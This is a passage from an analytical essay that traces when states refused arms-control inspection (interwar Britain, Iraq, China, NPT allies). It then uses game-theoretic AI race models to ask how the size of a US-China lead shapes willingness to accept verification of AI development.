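Propaganda makes the record harder to interpret. Zaidi and Dafoe report that both sides hoped to use the 1946 talks for publicity, and historians doubt that Moscow expected anyone to accept Gromyko's plan. Khrushchev said much the same about Open Skies. A state's refusal of an insincere offer is poor evidence of how it would respond to a serious one.

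These are only seven cases, all between the same two countries, and some of the same people shaped several of them. Gromyko, who answered Baruch in 1946, was foreign minister in 1985. Coe and Vaynman compared the Freeze with SALT I, and the early INF talks with the later ones, because each pair contains a failure and a success over similar weapons. Comparing such pairs is a good way to find out what changed, but it leaves out many other negotiations.

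The sources are also uneven. American officials' doubts are recorded in declassified papers, while much of the evidence on the Soviet side comes from memoirs. Some of these are by reformers such as Shevardnadze, who had won the argument and had reason to make their opponents' objections look like vanity.

The hardest problem is that the Soviet Union was usually both the weaker side and the more secretive one. It may have refused inspection because it was behind, because of its political system, or both. Telling these causes apart would require cases of a closed state that was far ahead or an open one that was far behind, and the American–Soviet record has hardly any of either.

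## When have states hidden weakness from inspectors, including from allies?

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain in the early 1930s had a free press and an elected government. Yet it opposed inspectors because they would show other countries, including its friend France, that it was weaker than they believed.

### Britain's bare cupboard, 1932–1935

A world disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. The peace treaty of 1919 had disarmed Germany, which now demanded equal rights. France would not limit its own forces without more security, and wanted inspectors to check any limits the conference agreed on.

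The British and French governments both knew that inspection could work. After 1919 the victorious powers had supervised disarmament in Germany, which included telling civil aviation from military. Coe and Vaynman found that even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that this supervision had succeeded. British officials worried about losing sight of German forces when it ended. The two governments also agreed that some weapons didn't need inspectors. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, thought it would soon hear about any new battleship, and the naval treaties of the period had no inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a country could call up reservists or convert an aircraft factory within months.

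Britain objected to receiving inspectors. In a 1932 memorandum, the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain could accept the shortages only while other countries didn't know about them. The navy minister, the First Lord of the Admiralty, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had to come to France's aid if Germany attacked. At a meeting of ministers in June 1933, one speaker argued that rigorous, permanent inspection would show France that this obligation was "of no use at all".

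The promise was valuable to Britain only while others believed it. It reassured France, might deter Germany, and supported Britain's request at the conference that France disarm. A French government that had seen the British stocks would probably have wanted a larger army instead. The ministers' argument on this point was about France, although Germany was the more dangerous country to inform.

Britain didn't consistently refuse inspection. *Powers' Arms*, a newspaper report from September 1933, describes it as having accepted French proposals for inspection with a trial period, in return for a firm French promise to disarm if the trial went well. Germany left the disarmament conference the next month.

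In February 1935 the British delegate, Lord Stanhope, told a meeting in Geneva that Britain would not accept on-the-spot investigation, even in a narrower agreement on the manufacture and sale of arms. Wilson described the announcement as "a severe shock" in *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*. William Strang of the British Foreign Office told him that he and Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, had argued for inspection but the Cabinet had overruled them. A French delegate complained that Britain wanted a blank cheque from France on German rearmament but would not help find out whether inspection worked. The refusal kept Britain's arms stocks secret, but it lost Britain some of the French trust that the secrecy was supposed to protect.

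Historians disagree about how much inspection mattered to the failure of the conference. Coe and Vaynman argue that British resistance to inspection caused the various attempts at general disarmament to fail. Richardson's 1969 thesis, *Problem of disarmament in British diplomacy, 1932-1934*, puts most of the blame on Britain's refusal to give France new security guarantees. Richardson relied mainly on published documents, whereas Coe and Vaynman cite Cabinet papers in which ministers spoke frankly. The two accounts are compatible, since a government that doubted it could honour its existing guarantee had good reason not to offer another. But I think Richardson is right that inspectors alone would not have saved the conference, because France wanted more protection against Germany, and inspections of British forces would have shown France how little protection it had.

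### Iraq and its inspectors, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent a body called UNSCOM to check. Sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors, who left in December 1998 shortly before American and British air strikes. When the United States invaded in 2003, it found no stockpiles.

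The best-known explanation is that Saddam Hussein was bluffing Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, draws on his FBI interrogation and finds this explanation feasible. If this explanation is right, Iraq is an extreme case of the bluff value of uncertainty, because its deterrent depended entirely on Iran believing it might have the weapons, and an honest inspection would have ended that belief.

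The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues instead that Saddam was protecting his own life. The inspectors needed to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had the job of concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. Coe and Vaynman, who draw on Koblentz's research, write that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

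The places where Iraq obstructed inspectors are the best evidence of whether it was bluffing Iran about its weapons or protecting the regime's security. Almost all the incidents involved palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites. A government that only wanted to keep Iran guessing could have blocked inspectors at any chemical plant. It would also have had to mislead Iran while repeatedly telling the Security Council in public that the weapons were gone. Koblentz found no evidence for the bluff theory and ample evidence against it.

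His argument is strongest for the late 1990s, when inspectors were in Iraq, and weaker for the next four years, when Iraq wouldn't let them return. In June 2004 Saddam told his FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction to keeping inspectors out. He said that inspectors would have shown Iran where it could do the most damage. By that account he was not quite bluffing, because he feared exposing targets as well as the absence of banned weapons. But he was a prisoner talking to his captors and had reasons to shape the story.

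Iraq also stopped expecting any reward for cooperating. It had secretly destroyed many of its weapons and admitted only to those the inspectors already knew about, hoping that this would be enough to end sanctions. Over time Saddam and his advisers came to believe that nothing Iraq did would end them. They had some reason to think so, since in 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that expects the same punishment whether or not it complies has nothing to lose by refusing inspection.

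According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam also believed that the United States must already know the true state of his programmes, which would have given him little reason to take risks to prove it. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before 1991 and most of the biological one for years afterwards. Inspectors learned about many hidden elements only when Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family quarrel.

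American officials treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, US intelligence agencies judged, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them because Iraq was good at hiding things. Some analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his security, but senior officials largely missed how much this mattered to him.

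An official who overlooks an innocent reason for obstruction can greatly overestimate the probability of guilt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official thinks Iraq is as likely to have the weapons as not, and that a guilty Iraq would obstruct inspectors nine times out of ten. If an innocent Iraq would do so only one time in ten, obstruction raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 90 percent. But if an innocent Iraq would obstruct them eight times in ten because its leader feared assassination, the probability rises only to 53 percent.

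Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and this time they could enter the palaces. They carried out about 700 inspections in less than four months and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded in March 2003. The war destroyed Saddam's regime, and he was hanged in 2006. It also killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war. That is probably too confident, since overthrowing Saddam was itself an American aim and the inspections of 2002 and 2003 did not dissuade American leaders from invading. But after years of Iraqi obstruction, American officials could explain a failure to find weapons as successful concealment, and inspectors who arrived late could not easily rule that out.

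UNSCOM was supposed to be a neutral body. Iraq didn't believe that it kept secrets from Washington, and Iraq seems to have been right.

### China's case for opacity

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. Its officials say that the intentions behind the weapons matter more than the number, and that China made its intentions clear when it tested its first bomb in 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. They also say that the two countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them before asking others to join in. On this view, asking a small nuclear power to be as open as a large one is unequal treatment, because openness is much riskier for the small one.

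Chinese scholars such as Li Bin and Wu Riqiang have explained why a state might hide the size of a small nuclear force. Such a force can deter a much larger one if the attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it, and keeping its size unknown can add to that uncertainty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has located 100 Chinese missiles, could destroy them all, and thinks China has between 100 and 120. It doesn't dare attack, because as many as 20 might survive to retaliate. If inspectors confirmed that China had exactly 100, the doubt that had protected China would vanish. If they confirmed 120, the attacker would know there were 20 more to find. Doubt about 20 missiles would hardly matter to the United States, whose submarines at sea could retaliate anyway.

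In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join its talks with Russia on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. China refused. At a meeting in Vienna that June, the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, publicised a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied in July that China would gladly join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. That year the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s, while the United States had several thousand warheads.

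*Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) reports that in 2020 Beijing believed the United States was trying to undermine its nuclear deterrent, and that some American officials feared China was seeking "a form of nuclear parity".

American officials respond to the Chinese argument by saying that secrecy can hide growth as easily as weakness. A government that doesn't know how many warheads its rival has or plans to have will prepare for a high number, and may build more weapons itself. American officials also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, commits its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

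Later events strengthened the American case. In 2021 researchers in the United States used commercial satellite images to show that China was building about 300 new missile silos. By 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads. The United States still has far more, and China can say that American missile defences forced it to expand. But opacity may have protected a small force at first and later hidden its growth, and outsiders could not tell when that change happened. The two governments held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. New START expired in February 2026, and China had not agreed to join a successor.

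China might accept some checks. Acton and colleagues propose that China and the United States stop producing uranium and plutonium for bombs and exchange confidential declarations of their stocks. They concede that this would benefit the United States more, because it has a surplus and stopped production long ago, while China probably wants to keep the option of making more. They argue that China might still be interested as part of a package of concessions, because it would learn more about American stocks, or because the alternative Washington prefers is a binding limit on China's nuclear forces.

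Even under the proposal, inspectors might have to enter enrichment plants in both countries to confirm that neither was making bomb-grade uranium, and they could never fully verify the declared stocks. Disclosing its uranium and plutonium stocks would also reveal the maximum number of warheads China could have, which is part of what its secrecy is meant to hide.

Acton and colleagues point out that in 2020 Beijing had not indicated whether it thought any arms control without reductions could make China safer. Until it does, outsiders can't easily tell whether China objects to being counted at all or only to being counted while it has fewer weapons.

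### Allies who feared for their industries

In the 1960s, two American allies without nuclear weapons were among the countries most worried about foreign inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep their bombs and asked all others to renounce them. Those that did had to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to all their civilian nuclear plants. The five had no such obligation, although their companies sold reactors and fuel in the same markets.

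West Germany and Japan had growing nuclear industries and expected to be at a disadvantage. Von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* lists the objections of industrialised countries: inspections would cost money, help competitors steal designs, and expose confidential contracts. Some West Germans also feared that Moscow would hamper their research by alleging that civilian projects were secretly meant for weapons.

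*Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a secret State Department report, relayed the American embassy's view that the West German debate could fairly be called "raging". The department's analysts thought the treaty's opponents had real commercial objections but cared more about political and military concerns.

President Johnson answered the commercial objections on 2 December 1967 by saying that he was not asking any country to accept inspections that the United States would refuse. He offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those with "direct national security significance" once the treaty's inspections began. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

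The offer therefore covered power stations, fuel factories and other civilian plants, but not the weapons complex. Inspections couldn't have shown whether the United States was making bombs, but that was already known. The offer was meant to put the same burden on American companies as on German and Japanese ones. Even that burden was limited, because the eventual agreement let Washington withdraw nuclear material from inspection by giving notice. The Soviet Union made no comparable agreement until 1985, and then listed only some power stations and research reactors.

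The agreement with the United States took effect in December 1980, 13 years after Johnson's speech. Inspecting every civilian plant in the nuclear-armed countries would have been expensive, so officials suggested a fifth to a third of the full inspection effort, mainly at advanced plants and those that competed internationally. The IAEA never reached that level. In 1986 its inspectors visited one American fuel factory and two American power reactors. They spent about 900 working days across all the nuclear-weapon states with agreements, compared with 7,400 elsewhere.

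*LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) reports that inspections in nuclear-armed countries did not quite go as intended. The main reason was that each extra inspection cost money and gave the agency almost no useful information about a country that already had the bomb. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that checking all nuclear material at about 875 locations in eight nuclear-armed countries would take 35,000 inspection days a year, when the IAEA needed 8,200 for its existing work. Under the director general who served until 2009, the agency's policy was to add inspections in these countries only if they brought a specific benefit or a member state paid. Some governments were still asking for more equal treatment in 2013.

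The offer seems to have done better at winning over reluctant allies. Von Baeckmann has no doubt that it encouraged other states to accept inspection, and cites the declaration West Germany made when it signed the treaty. He worked for the IAEA, which had an interest in the answer, but the sequence of events partly supports him. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, several years before the American agreement took effect. They were influenced by a public promise of inspections that had not yet begun.

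The superpowers' August 1967 draft of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty left the article on inspection blank. In his *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* of 18 January 1968, Johnson announced that the new draft contained an agreed text. West European countries were able to keep their own regional inspectorate, Euratom, and have the IAEA check its work. In 1970 and 1971, negotiators drew up standard inspection rules that confined routine visits to agreed points in a plant and relied heavily on instruments. These terms addressed the fear of industrial spying. Johnson's offer to open American plants to inspection did nothing to protect the secrets of a German factory, but it addressed unfairness by making inspection look less like a penalty for not having the bomb.

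Inspecting the leader's plants also had one technical benefit. At a British enrichment plant, the IAEA developed a test that showed inspectors only whether the uranium in a pipe was highly enriched.

An American president could make an offer like Johnson's today, to open commercial data centres to the same inspectors as Chinese ones. A national security exception would be harder to write now, because commercial and military AI are much less separate than civilian and military reactors were. An exception for everything that might help an enemy could leave very little to inspect.

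### Who else will read the report

In these cases, states often had to consider more than the rival in the inspection agreement. They also had allies, other enemies and a public at home, and for Britain the difficult audience was an ally. A state that wants its enemies to overestimate it usually wants its allies to do so too, because allies decide how much to spend on their own defence, and whose side to take, partly by how strong they think it is.

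A state may also need different audiences to believe different things. Iraq had to convince the Security Council that it had disarmed. If the Iran theory is even partly right, Iraq also wanted Iran to remain unsure. No honest inspection report could have done both, since the council's members could not have lifted sanctions without saying why. West Germany's government had to satisfy Washington, but also companies and politicians at home who would ask why their country should accept inspectors when America didn't. Johnson's promise helped the government mainly in answering those domestic critics.

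A confidential inspection report can't reliably hide a weakness from an ally if it goes to the rival, because the rival could show it to the ally. If Germany had learned in 1933 how little Britain had in store, it could have told Paris that Britain couldn't back its Locarno guarantee. France might have discounted a German claim, but not a finding from inspectors it trusted.

The United States could have a similar reason to hide weakness in AI. It wants other governments to build on American chips and models, and a long lead is one of its selling points. If inspectors found that the lead was only four months, some governments might decide they could safely buy from China too. Beijing may instead want to hide weakness from its own public. State media describe the gap as almost closed, so a verified gap of 16 months would be embarrassing even if Washington had known all along.

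Hiding a weakness from an ally also creates a problem that doesn't arise with a rival, because the ally keeps making plans that depend on help it may not get. The British ministers discussed what France would think if it learned the truth, but France would have to fight if the guarantee failed. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, the border region that the Locarno Treaty required Germany to keep demilitarised, and neither Britain nor France used force to stop them.

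Britain's forces were small enough to be well within any likely limit, so a finding that it had complied, without further detail, would have protected it better than a full report. But the British draft treaty of 1933 gave supervision to a commission on which every member state, including France, would have a seat.

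## How does the size of the lead change each side's choice?

The gap between rivals is central in race models, where two or more sides compete to build a powerful technology first and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection has no variable for who is ahead, and the historical cases can't separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being secretive. Most race models have no inspectors, but they show what rivals do when they learn how close they are to each other, which an inspection could reveal.

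### Why knowing the gap can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures hostility, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

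Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and losing would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the hostility between the teams. The laggard therefore gains by undercutting the leader if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't safely choose a level above that. At full hostility (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows full safety.

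If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, because they are probably behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency. But a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams.

| Capability range (μ) | Hostility (e) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
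|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Whether knowing both is more dangerous than knowing only one's own depends on how hostile the teams are and how much a team gains by cutting corners. In the last row, the teams are less hostile, and a team that drops all its precautions can make up for any shortfall in ability.

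An inspection that revealed the size of the gap would move two rivals from the fourth column to the fifth, which doubles the risk in the second row. An inspection that revealed only whether each side was keeping to a limit would reveal much less about the gap. However, the model does not include agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement needs.

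### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the better score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states race, and the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(dk₁) / (e^(dk₁) + e^(dk₂))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and d is the decisiveness of the race. At d = 0 the race is a coin toss. An advantage of 0.1 in k wins 52 percent of the time at d = 1, 65 percent at d = 6 and 88 percent at d = 20. As d grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

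Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is only worthwhile if it is likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness reduces risk. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less hard, but those that are close drop their precautions. In an example with strong hostility (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (d) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

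The race for the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness, the degree to which greater effort wins a race, can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it was clear that more effort would bring the bomb sooner. The United States spent heavily and went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, telling rivals how large the lead is will be more dangerous once they all know the last steps than it is now.

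Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in history. The Soviet Union revealed its progress by launching Sputnik, and the United States, which was close behind, rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. In the missile gap, secrecy drove the race, and they suggest that Moscow might have prevented it by revealing how few missiles it had. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since the United States had 40 missiles when it learned the truth in 1961 and still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

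If the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and in the model both take fewer precautions. A leader therefore has a reason to want inspectors in the laggard's laboratories even if it is sure of winning.

Hostility can also reverse the effect of the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. The number of months between the United States and China therefore isn't enough to predict how either will behave.

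### Paying the laggard to stay out

A leader might also change the laggard's choice by offering to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops its own research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies this deal.

In each period of the model, a side can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both sides. Any discovery might produce "transformative AI", which benefits whoever gets it first and permanently harms the other side. Under the deal, each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

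A deal isn't always easier when the gap is large. In one example, the breakthrough gives the winner 1 in every later period and costs the loser 4. The deal works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is three or more, the leader stops sharing, because it is no longer worried about being overtaken. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". When they reduce the loser's cost from 4 to 1, no gap works, because the leader has less to fear from a race. (In other examples, where the basic discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up by itself or accepts a deal.)

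The result can hold without verification because a laggard that does secret research has to fund it, can't use the results openly, and risks an accident that would reveal it. An honest laggard gets the leader's older discoveries for free. If the breakthrough is probably far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard is better off being honest. When the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the two can agree that the leader will share one discovery at fixed intervals. This agreement sometimes breaks down through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a while has nothing to share and appears to be cheating.

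Each of these extensions hides only one side's behaviour, so neither covers a deal in which both sides' behaviour is hidden, as it might be between the United States and China. Stafford and Trager also say that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice, although they expect hiring and purchases to reveal it.

Sharing technology with the laggard often works where paying it money fails. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind each year, until it can no longer threaten to race. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this won't accept the first payment. The same would apply to a laggard that only rented time on American data centres, since its own laboratories would learn little. Sharing technology gives the leader a reason to keep its commitments because the laggard remains able to race, but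 that would also make it hard to win support for the arrangement in Washington.

Stafford and Trager point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real bargain of this kind, in which states that renounced the bomb gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some historians dispute that the United States meant it as a trade. The treaty also came with inspectors, so it is poor evidence that verification is unnecessary. Many of the states that joined were American allies under American protection, whereas China would have to let its main rival reach the breakthrough first and then trust that rival.

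Their model shows why information may be less harmful than Armstrong and colleagues feared. Rivals can drop their precautions to win narrowly only if they know exactly what it takes to win, and Stafford and Trager argue that nobody yet knows what a transformative AI requires. In a race with many rounds, information also lets each side reward the other's restraint and punish its cheating.

### When a lead might become permanent

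The mutual warning scheme Daley describes is a more modest bargain because both sides would only have to announce their largest training runs. It would appeal to both only if they expect development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a long-lasting monopoly, and the drawbacks of an emergency effort to catch up outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

The condition about monopoly is the one most likely to fail. A leader whose advantage of a few months will be gone next year gains little from surprise, and may itself be surprised the year after. If the lead could become permanent, only the laggard still has a reason to join, because a warning gives it a last chance to respond. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable to each other, and Daley doubts that a race for a monopoly offers a comparable basis for restraint.

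Each side's choice depends on what its government believes about the lead, rather than its actual size. A leader that wrongly thought its lead was decisive would refuse, and one that failed to notice a decisive lead might sign. Beliefs can also change quickly. Daley adds that as governments change their minds about how decisive the race is, disclosure that used to reassure them may begin to alarm them, much as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues when d rises.

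### How far ahead a cheat could get

A leader that doesn't expect a monopoly still has to ask what would happen if its rival signed and then cheated. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reduce the question to one inequality. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let W be the value of winning the race, p the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

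W(1 − p)q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable while q is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so even a slight advantage from cheating first would make the agreement unstable.

Verification lowers q by shortening the time that cheating goes unnoticed. If each side would notice cheating almost at once, the cheater gains little before its rival starts racing too, and q stays near one half for evenly matched sides. Aarne and Petrie prefer agreements that only check compliance to agreements enforced by chips that block forbidden work, because a state that secretly found a way round such chips could race ahead while its rival was still restricted.

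Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how the delay matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to the same top speed, while safety research advances at a fraction g of that top speed. If the best model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

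Two firms that are level give up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) if both slow to the pace of safety research. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α. These amounts divide the possibilities into three bands:

- If the disaster rate from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), level firms can't sustain restraint, whether or not they can monitor each other.
- If it lies between the two amounts, restraint can last, but so can an all-out race. Restraint generally requires that each firm find out about the other's progress soon enough.
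- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last however long the delay.

Better monitoring therefore matters most in the middle band. There, a firm that secretly races for a time L before its rival notices gains a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half and the rival takes six months to notice, the cheating firm ends up three months of full-speed work ahead. It keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed. Companies use models internally for months before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time it takes rivals to notice.

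In the cooperative outcome when one firm starts ahead, the leader slows down if its model isn't too far ahead of safety research. The follower races until it draws level, and then both go at the pace of safety research. The leader gives up its lead only because it expects the follower to slow down on catching up. In one example, a leader facing a rival that will never slow gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows and 0.3448 if it races, so it races. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier 2026 paper in which a firm that stops can't start again, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they can't monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition.

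Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The comparison is difficult because profits in their model rise smoothly with capability, and finishing first earns nothing extra. A government that expects a decisive lead would give up much more by slowing down than a firm that expects a somewhat larger market share.

### Signing and leaving as the gap changes

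The inequality of Aarne and Petrie also applies to the decision to sign, but the two sides then have different chances of winning. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a race. With W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard. Aarne and Petrie say that such a leader might still join on plausible assumptions, and it would if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Otherwise the laggard would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08, which would still leave it much better off than racing.

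But the laggard's concessions have to last as long as the limit does. A laggard that used the agreement to catch up would have less reason to keep making them, and the leader can foresee that. This is the problem Fearon describes, that a state may not keep its promises once it is stronger.

Any agreement has to say when its limits will be relaxed, and Finke expects this choice, too, to depend sensitively on the gap at signing. A condition such as "when AI can be developed safely" is closer to the agreement's purpose than a fixed date but harder to check. Finke thinks a larger gap would let the parties put more weight on that purpose, assuming the leader cares mainly about the dangers of AI. If the leader cared more about staying ahead, the laggard should prefer a fixed date, because a vague condition would give the leader room to argue for keeping the limits.

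Most comparable treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement that was previously well behind got enough chips for a training run at the limit and started to build a data centre, members would need to be free to respond before it was finished. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of 86 international agreements that other researchers have studied.

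A notice period that protects members from an outsider also affects the balance between them. A leader seven months ahead could announce its departure, wait four months and start racing while still ahead, if its lead had lasted under the agreement. A laggard that had almost caught up might leave because its chance of winning had risen. A narrowing gap therefore makes the leader more likely to stay and the laggard less likely. With W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, however, both would stay if their chances were 55 and 45 percent, as racing would be worth about 0.74 to the leader and 0.61 to the laggard. A widening gap is more dangerous to the agreement, because at some point the leader does better by leaving.

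Expectations also matter before anyone signs. A side that expects to gain ground will want to wait or to sign for only a short time, while its rival will want to sign now and for longer.

### Near tie, modest lead, decisive lead

The next table uses the same inequality to show how worried about catastrophe a leader must be to prefer an equal agreement to a race. The three chances of winning are illustrative. The laggard prefers the agreement in every case, even if it sees no risk of catastrophe.

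| Position | Leader's chance of winning a race | Risk of catastrophe needed if winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 55% | None | 9% |
| Modest lead | 80% | 17% | 38% |
| Decisive lead | 95% | 30% | 47% |

The figures probably make agreement look too easy, because they are based on the assumption that losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe. As Aarne and Petrie admit, most governments would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI.

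**In a near tie**, both sides should accept inspectors who check compliance with an equal limit. Neither can count on winning, and if the race is decisive, both would take the fewest precautions. Neither should want the inspectors to report the exact gap, because learning that they are nearly level might make both race faster if the agreement broke down. The laggard should refuse a deal that reserves the breakthrough for the leader, as it does in Stafford and Trager's example when it is only one discovery behind. All these models assume that both sides understand and fear the risk of disaster. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has much less reason to hold back, however close the race.

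**When the lead is modest and uncertain**, as most estimates suggest the United States' lead is, the laggard should accept inspection for the warning it provides, as long as the inspectors don't learn enough to hurt it. The leader's choice is close. It should accept if it takes the danger seriously and would catch cheating early, and refuse if it privately believes that its lead is much longer than others think. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favors acceptance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence, finds that this uncertainty gives a confident frontrunner less reason to race.

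These models assume that inspectors cost nothing, and they leave out leakage. If inspections taught the laggard enough to cut the leader's chance of winning a later race from 80 to 70 percent, the value of that race to the leader would fall from 1.08 to about 0.95. The leader would bear that loss if the agreement collapsed, and that risk might be enough to stop it from signing. The race models and Coe and Vaynman's model each describe half of the decision, and nobody seems to have combined them.

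**With a decisive lead**, the leader should refuse unless it is very afraid of what it is building. If winning is worth 1.5 (W = 1.5), even a leader certain to win should accept a limit if it thinks racing carries more than a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. The laggard should accept almost any inspection, but it has little to offer in return. It may be able to threaten sabotage, which these calculations leave out. If the leader expected sabotage to reduce its chance of winning from 95 to 65 percent, then with W at 1.5 it would prefer the agreement even if it saw no risk of catastrophe. But a laggard that sees it is about to lose for good may carry out the sabotage instead of using the threat to bargain.

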